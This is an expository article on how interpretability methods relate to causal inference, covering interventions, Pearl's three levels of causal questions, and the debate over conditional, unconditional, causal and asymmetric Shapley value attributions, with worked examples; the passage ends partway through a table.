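# Interpretability and causality in machine learning: why the link is hard to make precise

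## Causal models, interventions and the explanations offered for predictors

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of learned predictors understandable to people. It is also called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. A predictor is a function learned from data that maps inputs to an output, such as an applicant's records to a credit score or the opening of a sentence to its next word. A training procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Because nobody writes down the rule the function follows, it may be very accurate while nobody can say why it gives a particular answer.

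Researchers do not agree on how to define interpretability. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) collected definitions then in use, including the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the decisions. A system can meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, a clerk who has watched a loan system for years may be able to predict its refusals without knowing what causes them. Many researchers prefer the first definition and hold that to explain a predictor is to say what causes its behaviour. They take their vocabulary from the theory of causal models.

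### Seeing and setting

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from the variables that directly affect it. The usual notation is X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i), where Pa_i (the "parents") are the direct causes of X_i in the model and U_i stands for every influence the model leaves out. The equations run only from cause to effect, so if rain causes mud, rain appears in the equation for mud but not the other way around. Each equation also represents a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle disrupt without changing the others.

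An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this as replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving all the other equations alone, which relies on each equation being separately changeable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this formalism, writes the operation as do(X = x).

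An invented example shows why the notation is needed. A hundred men and a hundred women have the same illness, and eighty of the men and twenty of the women take a certain drug. The drug has no effect, and 70 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women recover with or without it. Among the hundred people who took it, 56 men and 6 women recover, a rate of 62 per cent. Among the hundred who did not, the rate is 38 per cent. So P(recovery | drug) = 0.62, and seeing that a patient takes the drug is good reason to expect recovery. But if a doctor gave the drug to all two hundred, 70 men and 30 women would recover, the same as if nobody had taken it, so P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5. The two probabilities differ because sex is a confounder, a common cause of taking the drug and of recovering.

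With the right assumptions, one can sometimes work out the effect of setting X from records in which X was only observed. If sex, Z, is the only common cause, then P(Y | do(X = x)) is the sum over z of P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), which in the example gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that the assumptions of a three-variable model of this shape have no testable consequences, so the data can neither support nor refute them. The formula also can't be applied if all the men and none of the women take the drug, because there is no record of a woman who took it.

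An experimenter can change X without performing an intervention on X. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug, and they recover because someone in a white coat handed them a pill, whatever was in it. The experimenter has changed who takes the drug, but has also affected recovery by another route. The philosopher James Woodward therefore sets four conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y: it alone must determine X; it must affect Y only through X, if at all; it must not be caused by anything that affects Y by a path that bypasses X; and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

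### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to language models, the predictors behind chatbots. Their example is refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Their variable is a set of activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output.

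| Kind of question | Notation | Asked about a patient | Asked about a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y \| x) | What does this symptom tell me about the disease? | Do certain activations go along with refusal? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | If we overwrite those activations, does the rate of refusal change? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? |

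In the last row, x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and y_x is what would have happened had X been x. Each answer supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. If activations are associated with refusal, a researcher can detect refusal from that layer of the network, but the layer may or may not help produce it. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, the edit works under the conditions tested, but this does not establish that the layer is the mechanism of refusal.

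More observational data does not close the gap between observing a system and intervening on it. *Causation and Manipulability* demonstrates this with two equations, Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V. Substituting the first into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), which no longer contains Y. This new equation, paired with the first, agrees with the original pair on every value of X, Y and Z that could be recorded without intervening. But the two pairs differ as causal models, because the original implies that an intervention raising Y by one unit raises Z by c, while the new pair implies that it has no effect on Z. A predictor trained on such records could forecast Z well and still contain nothing that shows which causal model is correct.

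Experiments alone cannot answer counterfactual questions, for a different reason. A trial can show that a drug helps on average, but nobody can observe how a patient who took it would have fared that same day without it.

"Counterfactual" has a second meaning in this literature, and Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn against confusing the two. A "counterfactual explanation" of a prediction is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. For example, a system might have granted a loan if the form had listed a slightly higher income. A program finds this change by editing the form and rerunning the predictor. Pearl's counterfactual concerns what would have happened if the applicant had actually earned more, in which case their debts and address might also have been different.

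### Explanation as knowing what would have been different

The idea that explanation involves finding causes is much older than computers. Its most influential form in this field is Woodward's. On his account, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different under interventions on the things it depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The strength of the field can be derived from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the charge along it. This derivation is an explanation because the same law also gives what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, taking birth control pills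 does not explain a man's failure to become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either.

Such explanations hold over a limited range. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but this holds only until the spring is stretched too far. Woodward calls this property invariance, and considers a generalisation more explanatory if it holds under a wider range of interventions. Many explanations of predictors have a narrow range by design. One popular family fits a straight line to the predictor's behaviour near a single input, and the line may be badly wrong further away.

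Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies Woodward's account to an imaginary patient, Jack, whom a predictor has diagnosed with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. The treatment is dangerous, and Jack wants to know why he got this result. The software company replies that the predictor is very accurate, which does not explain his diagnosis. A better explanation would offer generalisations about the predictor that are at least roughly true, imply that setting the inputs to Jack's values produces the diagnosis, and correctly state the different output that some other setting would produce. If an analyst lowers only the heart rate in Jack's record and the diagnosis disappears, heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction.

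Watson concludes that all work on interpretability is causal inquiry, whether or not its practitioners call it that. But some methods justify a prediction by showing a typical training example of the predicted class, and without a contrasting example it is hard to see which "what if" question they answer. Several philosophers also deny that all explanation is causal, even in physics. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a person who asks why a predictor gave one output rather than another is asking what would have changed the output.

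### What the methods deliver

Interpretability methods differ in which part of the predictor they examine and whether they change anything. The definitions here follow the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Feature attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a line in a medical record) a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, builds on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. Different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

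The other methods examine what happens inside the network. A neural network computes in layers, each taking the activations of the previous layer and producing new ones. A probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to test whether they reveal some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this does not show whether the network uses it.

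Ablation removes part of the network's state, typically by replacing some activations with zero or with their average, and measures how much worse the output gets. Activation patching instead replaces activations with those the network computed on another input. If M is a score computed from the output, the effect of a set of components S on input x is M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)), so a large difference means S mattered for this input, given this replacement.

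A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. A circuit is a set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism behind some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling it to see whether the behaviour disappears, then disabling everything else instead to see whether the behaviour remains.

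### The network as its own causal model

A trained network fits the definition of a causal model exactly. Its variables are the inputs, the activations and the output. The code specifies the function that computes each activation from earlier variables. A researcher can overwrite any activation and run the rest of the computation, which is the intervention do(X = x).

Watson lists three old obstacles to causal knowledge: the future may not resemble the past, hidden common causes may be at work, and nobody can observe what did not happen. None of them applies to a predictor that has stopped learning, always gives the same output for the same input, and can be queried freely. Its parameters are fixed, its code contains every cause, and the analyst can run the same case again with one thing changed.

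Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, holding that claims about what a model would have done under an untested intervention remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions are closer than they look. Anyone can rerun a prompt with specified activations overwritten. But testing what would have happened "had the model recognised this request as harmful" requires first establishing which activations carry that recognition, and the code does not contain that information.

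So complete access leaves three choices open, and the answer depends on all of them.

One is the choice of system. Watson describes a predictor trained to judge which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. "Asthma lowers the risk" is a true causal statement about the program, since switching that entry to "yes" lowers its output, but it is false of patients, and a hospital that acted on it could send home the people in most danger. Jack's question is ambiguous in the same way, since he may be asking what in the program produced the diagnosis or what in his body makes it true.

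A causal explanation also depends on the choice of variables. If the last step of a network adds two activations, n1 and n2, the output has two causes. The sum s = n1 + n2 and the difference d = n1 − n2 describe the same state, since they determine n1 and n2. In these terms, the output has one cause, s, and d has no effect on it. Both descriptions are correct and consistent with every experiment on the network. The choice is pressing in real networks because a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated.

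Even after choosing the variables, a researcher must choose how to intervene on them. Suppose the neuron n1 equals 5 on every input and is added directly to the output. Setting n1 to zero lowers the output by 5, but setting it to its average, or to its value on another input, changes nothing. Zeroing measures what the network would lose without n1, while the other two replacements measure how much n1 helps distinguish one input from another. A claim that n1 "matters" is therefore incomplete without the replacement the researcher used.

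### Five views of the connection

The literature has not settled on one account of how explanation and causation are related. Carloni and colleagues reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications on causality and explainable AI and found "no clear vision" of whether either field depends on the other. They sorted the work into three perspectives. Some authors criticise explainable AI for lacking causality. Others use explanations of predictors to generate hypotheses about the world, which scientists can then test by experiment. A third group treats causality as the basis for explanation, and some of its members hold that having a causal model of a system already explains the system. The reviewers favour the third perspective. Their search required the phrase "explainable AI" or a close variant in the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed much of the work on the internals of language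 models, where researchers generally use the term "interpretability".

With that work included, and with the three choices in mind, five views stand out:

- An explanation says which inputs cause the program's output, so an analyst may set each input freely, even to combinations that never occur in life.
- An explanation should follow causes in the world, so that a change to one input carries through to the others that depend on it.
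- An explanation names an algorithm that the network carries out, and is correct if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm, a relation known as causal abstraction.
- A causal claim about a network must be identifiable, meaning that the available evidence and the stated assumptions fix its answer, at least up to a known set of equivalents.
- People choose the variables of an explanation to suit a purpose, and the test of the choice is whether the explanation serves that purpose.

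## The view that an explanation says which inputs cause the program's output

On the first of these views, explaining an output means saying how much each input contributed to causing it. Datta, Sen and Zick developed an early version for auditing automated decisions in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). They imagine a moving company whose hiring program receives each applicant's gender, lifting strength and a few other facts. Men in the data lift more on average, and the program approves only 20 per cent of women. It could be rejecting women for their gender or for their strength, and the difference matters in US discrimination law because a moving company can argue that it needs strong staff. An auditor replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random value and finds that the approval rate doesn't change. Randomising the strength entry raises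 women's hiring by 20 per cent. The auditor concludes that strength influences the program's decisions about women more than gender does.

The auditor did not need to know how gender and strength are related in life. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains why by separating an object's true features from the inputs given to the program. Normally each input equals the corresponding true feature, but the auditor can enter a different value in the form without changing the applicant. The program receives information about the applicant only through the form, so the causal model has an arrow from each true feature to its input and an arrow from each input to the output. The true features may also affect one another, but this does not alter what happens when someone changes an input.

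As in the asthma example, the output here is the program's answer, not the fact it predicts. Typing a value into a field meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention as closely as anything could, because the typing alone determines the field's value and can affect the output only through that value.

### Sharing out the credit

Changing one input at a time can miss causes that work together. Datta and colleagues describe a program that approves only people who are both old and rich. If we change only the age or only the wealth of a young, poor applicant, the program still rejects them, although both inputs matter. Such cases are common in practice. Datta and colleagues trained a predictor of income on census data, and for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the result.

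They therefore borrowed a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what a set S of members would earn without the others. The Shapley value of member i, out of n, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the probability that, if the members arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

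- The shares add up to the total.
- Members who add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- A member who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in each.

To apply this to a predictor f, an analyst treats the inputs as members and must decide what v(S) means, because a program that expects ten numbers will not run on four. There are two usual ways to "drop" the other inputs, and both take an average:

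- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- Unconditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], where R is the set of remaining inputs

Suppose the only known input is an income of 30,000. The conditional version averages the output over people who earn 30,000, using their actual debts and addresses. The unconditional version sets everyone's income to 30,000, leaves their debts and addresses unchanged, and averages the output over these edited records. Many authors call the first version "observational" and the second "marginal" or "interventional". The two agree if the features are independent.

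Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP in 2017 using the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, their software approximated it with the unconditional one, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because the unconditional average was the right quantity to compute.

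### Why the unconditional average is an intervention

Their argument takes three steps. An analyst who sets the inputs in S to x_S cuts the arrows from the true features to those inputs. This changes nobody's true features, so the remaining inputs still come from the same people in the same proportions, and any correlations among them survive. The output is f of whatever the program receives. Putting these together gives

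E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = Σ_r f(x_S, r) × P(X_R = r) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

which is the unconditional average. It is the same formula that corrected for sex in the drug example, with the remaining inputs in the place of sex. The conditional average has P(X_R = r | X_S = x_S) instead of P(X_R = r). That is the right weighting for someone who has seen a person's income and is guessing their debts, but typing an income into a form provides no information about anyone's debts.

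A program returns an output for any combination of inputs, including combinations that no record contains, so missing records cannot block the calculation as they can in the drug example. Critics of the view object to using combinations that appear in no record.

### Two identical features

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that ignores one of its inputs. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, and let the two features be either both 0 or both 1, with probability 1/2 each. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1, which is 1/2 above the average output, and this 1/2 is to be divided between the two inputs.

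| | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither input) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x1 only) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2 only) | 1 | 1/2 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Credit to x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The averages differ only when x2 alone is known. Observing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is also 1, so the conditional average is 1. Setting x2 to 1 doesn't change the probability that x1 is 0, so the unconditional average stays at 1/2. With the conditional average, whichever input is added first is credited with the whole increase of 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/4. With the unconditional average, x2 contributes nothing in either order.

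The conditional result is consistent with Shapley's rule that a member who adds nothing gets nothing. The rule applies to v, not f, and the second input does add something under the conditional v, even though f ignores it. Shapley's theorem gives a unique division for any v, so it cannot settle which version to use. A stricter rule would give zero to every input that f ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that, of the two versions, only the unconditional one obeys this rule.

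The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health survey records of 25,535 people to fit a linear model (a weighted sum) that predicts death within five years. They left body mass index out of the model. The conditional version still gave it credit, because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs, and gave those inputs correspondingly less.

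Whether this is a defect depends on what the analyst is looking for. A bank might delete gender from its forms and still have a predictor that relies on stand-ins for gender. Only the conditional version can detect this, because the unconditional version gives zero credit to any feature that is not an input. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the conditional credits then depend on which columns the analyst chooses to list. In the example above, adding a third identical column that f also ignores cuts the credit of x1 from 1/4 to 1/6, although the program has not changed. The conditional version also takes a lot of work, because d inputs give 2^d sets, each with its own conditional distribution. The analyst has to estimate these distributions by modelling the data separately from the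 predictor.

### Inputs that could not occur

The main objection to the unconditional version is that it runs the program on records that could not exist. In the two-feature example, computing v(x2 only) requires the output for (0, 1), although the features are always equal. This is harmless there because the formula for f is known, but it can be a problem for a learned predictor, which was fitted only to combinations that occur.

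Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from other records almost always produces a row that breaks this rule, and training did not determine what the predictor should do with such a row. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a similar example of children under 16 with driving licences. In the same way, keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling in the rest from another image produces a picture that is not a digit.

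Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues made this complaint precise in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). The data manifold is the set of input combinations that can actually occur, often a thin surface within the space of all combinations. If the features obey a constraint on that surface, one can use it to rewrite a predictor without changing its output for any real case. In the two-feature example, g(x1, x2) = x2 agrees with f on every possible record. But the unconditional version gives all the credit to x1 for f and all of it to x2 for g, while the conditional version gives 1/4 to each input in both cases.

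They tested this on a neural network trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, yet the unconditional credit for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional credits of the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on the unconditional version might have cleared the retrained network of a bias it still had. Kumar and colleagues cite a case of deliberate deception, in which researchers built predictors that discriminated on realistic records but not on the artificial ones that a popular SHAP tool generates.

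*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a small case in which the effect of impossible inputs can be calculated exactly. The input x1 follows a bell curve around zero, and x2 is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises with slope 1 when x1 is negative and slope 3 when it is positive. One program could compute this as x1 + 2·x1·x2. Another could be a decision tree that first checks x2 and, for values of x1 missing from that branch's training data, returns the output for the nearest value that was included. The two programs agree on every possible record. At x1 = −2 and x2 = 0, both return −2, but by Rozenfeld's formulas the unconditional credit for x2 is about +0.6 for the first program and −1.1 for the second. For a tree that never checked x2, the credit would be zero.

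A defender of the view can reply that these are three different programs, because they behave differently when someone changes x2 alone, and an account of each program should include that difference. Likewise, the retrained census network had stopped responding to the entry for sex, and its remaining bias came through other entries. The unconditional credits are therefore correct statements about the effects of inputs. Rozenfeld adds that the trouble comes from sparse data and poor extrapolation, which are practical problems that one can at least partly fix.

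The reply is sound, but it means accepting that the credits describe the whole program, including parts that no applicant will ever reach. A person asking about one prediction may have no interest in those parts. Rozenfeld's own remedy computes credits separately within groups of realistic records, such as each age group of drivers in a French insurance dataset, and then shares out the differences between the groups. To share them out, the analyst must say which features cause which, so the remedy loses some of the view's main attraction because it again depends on causal knowledge of the world.

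### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, argued that neither version is right in general. In their view, the unconditional version is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular predictor behaves, while the conditional version is "true to the data" and suits someone who wants to learn about the relationships the predictor picked up.

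Their example for the first case is a refused borrower. They trained a predictor of default on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their credit for the prediction, once with the unconditional method and once with the conditional one. They then set up to ten features, in order of rank, to their average values and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the unconditional ranking, because the conditional ranking gave high places to features that were merely correlated with influential ones, and changing those features had little effect.

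For the second case, they took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a group of similar ones and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the unconditional one. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want the conditional ranking, because a gene the model left out may still be the one that affects the response.

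The loan result was close to guaranteed, though, because the unconditional credit of input i in a linear model is β_i(x_i − μ_i), its weight times its distance from the average. That is also how much the score changes when someone sets the input to its average. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness. They compared both versions against this expression on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and the unconditional version was closer.

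By contrast, a test by Frye and colleagues favored the conditional version. They made synthetic data with 20 features that normally moved together and a few outliers in which the first five moved the opposite way. A predictor identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the most credit. By this standard, the unconditional version was wrong for a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, and the conditional version did far better. But the standard was based on how the data were made, and the predictor may have detected some outliers in another way. In all three tests, the researchers measured success by the quantity their preferred version is meant to capture, so someone who wanted the other quantity would have little reason to change their mind.

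In the gene experiment, when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, the unconditional version also recovered more of the true genes than with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages had taken six hours. So a scientist interested in the data does not always need the conditional version, and may do better with a different predictor.

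In the conditional version, as the predictor's outputs approach the true probabilities, v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in S, which does not depend on the predictor. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. They trained a separate predictor of LSD use for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten other drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added. These gains matched the conditional credits of a single predictor that used all ten.

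### Analyses since 2024

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version is unsound and that nobody should use it with correlated features. With two features, it averages the credits calculated as if x1 caused x2 with those calculated as if x2 caused x1. In the example of the identical features, the first calculation gives all the credit to x1 and the second gives it all to x2, so the average is 1/4 each. On this reading, the conditional version treats a correlation as two causal links in opposite directions, even though there may be no causal link in either direction.

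This is a good reason not to read conditional credits as effects. But they may still be useful to someone who wants to know how informative each feature is, which is all that "true to the data" needs to mean.

The unconditional version has become the usual choice in practice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software packages use it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for decision trees, use it by default. The same paper credits Janzing and colleagues with the causal interpretation of the unconditional version. Some authors now routinely write it with do() notation, as in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026).

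The conditional version is still used where the other is impossible or irrelevant. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who have a predictor's past outputs but cannot run it. Because they cannot change an input and observe the result, they can only use explanations that are true to the data.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value. The variant they rated clearest draws every missing feature independently of all the others, which creates even more impossible records than the ordinary unconditional version. People may find it easier to think about one input at a time, but a clear explanation can still be misleading.

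Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the fullest recent treatment in their July survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They classify methods that split a prediction into a sum of contributions, and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. They find that the choice of v often matters more than any other choice in Shapley methods. The unconditional version suits the question of how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to a reference value, and the conditional version suits the question of how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. They say that which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question.

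Their simplest illustration involves no correlation. Let f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 and take the input (1, 1). If it is compared with (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. If it is compared with (1, 0), x2 gets all the credit, because x1 is the same in both. Neither answer is wrong. Datta and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2016, when they suggested that a person who asks why they fared differently from someone else should get a comparison with the other person's record rather than with random draws from the population. Sarpong and Commey want authors to state such choices, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

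On this evidence, the dispute is mostly about which question to ask. The predictor and the distribution of the data determine both sets of credits, and the two sides agree on what those credits are. Janzing and colleagues are right that the unconditional version is the causal one if "cause" refers to the program's inputs. But they have not shown that everyone who asks for an explanation wants to know about the program's inputs, or wants an average that includes impossible records.

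Sarpong and Commey also warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. These assumptions are needed to draw conclusions about the world, but not to say what happens when someone edits the form. Separating inputs from true features therefore removes most of the apparent conflict with Janzing and colleagues.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, set out what those assumptions are. They consider the simplest edit, which switches one input from 0 to 1 and holds the others fixed. They prove that an input has a non-zero average effect on the output exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that four things hold:

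- The predictor has learned the true probabilities.
- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure that produced them.
- No relevant variable is missing.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. If a direct cause of the outcome is missing but the data include one of that cause's causes or effects, the test still finds the right features, along with some false ones. If the data include neither, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effects of editing the inputs support no causal claim about the world.

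## The view that an explanation should follow causes in the world

Many people who ask for an explanation want to learn something about the world that editing a form may not show. A refused borrower wants to know what to do differently, and a doctor wants to know what to treat. When they act, other things change too. For example, someone who finds a better-paid job will usually save more. On this view, an explanation should follow the causal links between features in the world, so that a change to one feature also changes those that depend on it.

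Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue for this view using a program that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the program predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Unconditional Shapley values explain both predictions in almost the same way, by the temperature. But 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December, so most people would mention the season. Unconditional Shapley values attribute little to the season because they count only direct effects, and the season affects rentals largely through the weather.

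Heskes and colleagues appeal to a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. They did not test whether users prefer such explanations, and they call for studies to find out.

### Two ways to add causal knowledge

Causal Shapley values keep Shapley's formula and change what v(S) means:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression, but their intervention changed only the program's input, whereas here it changes the real feature. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Each feature's credit then has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output when the feature takes its value and the features not yet set keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change in output when those features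 change in response to the intervention.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another method, which keeps the conditional average but changes the weight given to each order in which features can join. Shapley's formula weights every order equally, while theirs gives weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds. They also describe the reverse, which favours immediate causes. Their method satisfies all of Shapley's conditions except the one that gives equal shares to members who add equal amounts. They argue that this condition is unsuitable when one feature completely determines another, because an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause.

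They tried this on a network that predicts high or low income from census data. They required age, sex, race and native country to come before eight other features, such as education and marital status. The ordinary conditional version had given sex little credit. With this ordering, sex received the most credit of any feature, because it helps to predict other features, such as occupation and working hours. It accounted for about 3 per cent of the network's accuracy, which is a lot when 76 per cent of people fall into one of the two classes.

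### Turning the arrow

The program with two identical features shows how much an explanation can depend on the arrows in the causal graph. As before, f(x1, x2) = x1, the features are always equal, and an increase of 1/2 has to be divided between them at the input (1, 1).

| Link between the features | Causal credit to x1 and x2 | Asymmetric credit to x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 0 and 1/2 |
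| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Each affects the other | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

In the causal version, the credits depend on what happens to feature 1 when someone sets only feature 2. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 also makes feature 1 equal to 1, and the credits match those of the conditional version. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 2 has no effect on feature 1, and the credits match those of the unconditional version.

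The asymmetric version uses the conditional average, so the first feature to join gets all the credit, and the arrow determines which feature joins first. In the last two rows, neither feature comes first, so the method averages over both orders. Heskes and colleagues consider this result wrong when a hidden cause affects both features, because changing feature 2 would not change feature 1.

The program and the records are identical in all four rows, so an analyst cannot find the right row by querying the program or collecting more records of the same kind. The analyst needs knowledge from another source. If the analyst draws the arrow the wrong way, the asymmetric version gives all the credit to the wrong feature.

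Asymmetric credits can also change when the analyst adds an arrow that represents no real effect. Suppose a program outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric credits become 0 and 1/2, because the first input alone gives no information about the output. The causal credits stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues think the causal order should restrict the order of joining only when events have a clear sequence in time.

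Neither method needs a complete causal diagram. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, offers both. The user must sort features into groups and say which groups affect which. For causal Shapley values, the user must also say whether the features within each group share hidden common causes. In the bicycle study, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then season, then weather, and said they did not know how the weather variables affect one another.

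A defender of the view can say that a rough causal order is often beyond dispute. For example, education does not change anyone's age. Anyone who uses the unconditional version to describe the full effect of changing a person's circumstances is also making a causal assumption, that none of the features affects another.

### What an accurate predictor can hide

Knowing how the features cause one another is not enough for someone who wants to change the outcome itself. Causal Shapley values measure effects on the prediction, which may depend on features that have no effect on the outcome. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that a predictor can use effects of the outcome as well as its causes. It can also use features that only help it reconstruct a hidden influence on the outcome.

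They simulated data from a known causal model and fitted a weighted sum to five features:

ŷ = 0.329·x1 + 0.323·x2 − 0.327·x3 + 0.342·x4 + 0.334·x5

The model explained 94 per cent of the variation in the outcome. All five weights are about the same size, but x3, x4 and x5 do not cause the outcome.

A simple causal model shows how such weights can arise. Suppose y is x1 + x2 plus noise, x5 is y plus noise, and x4 is y + x3 plus noise, with equal amounts of noise. Then x1 + x2, x5 and x4 − x3 are equally good estimates of y. The best prediction is their average, which gives every feature a weight of 1/3, except x3, which gets −1/3. Here x3 has no connection with y, and the predictor uses it only to remove its influence from x4. Raising x3 on the form therefore lowers the prediction, but raising it in the world would not change y.

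In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, show how this could mislead a company. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, trained a model to predict renewal from eight features, and compared the features' SHAP values with their true effects. They left out of the training data how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had encountered.

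| Feature | Relation to renewal in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
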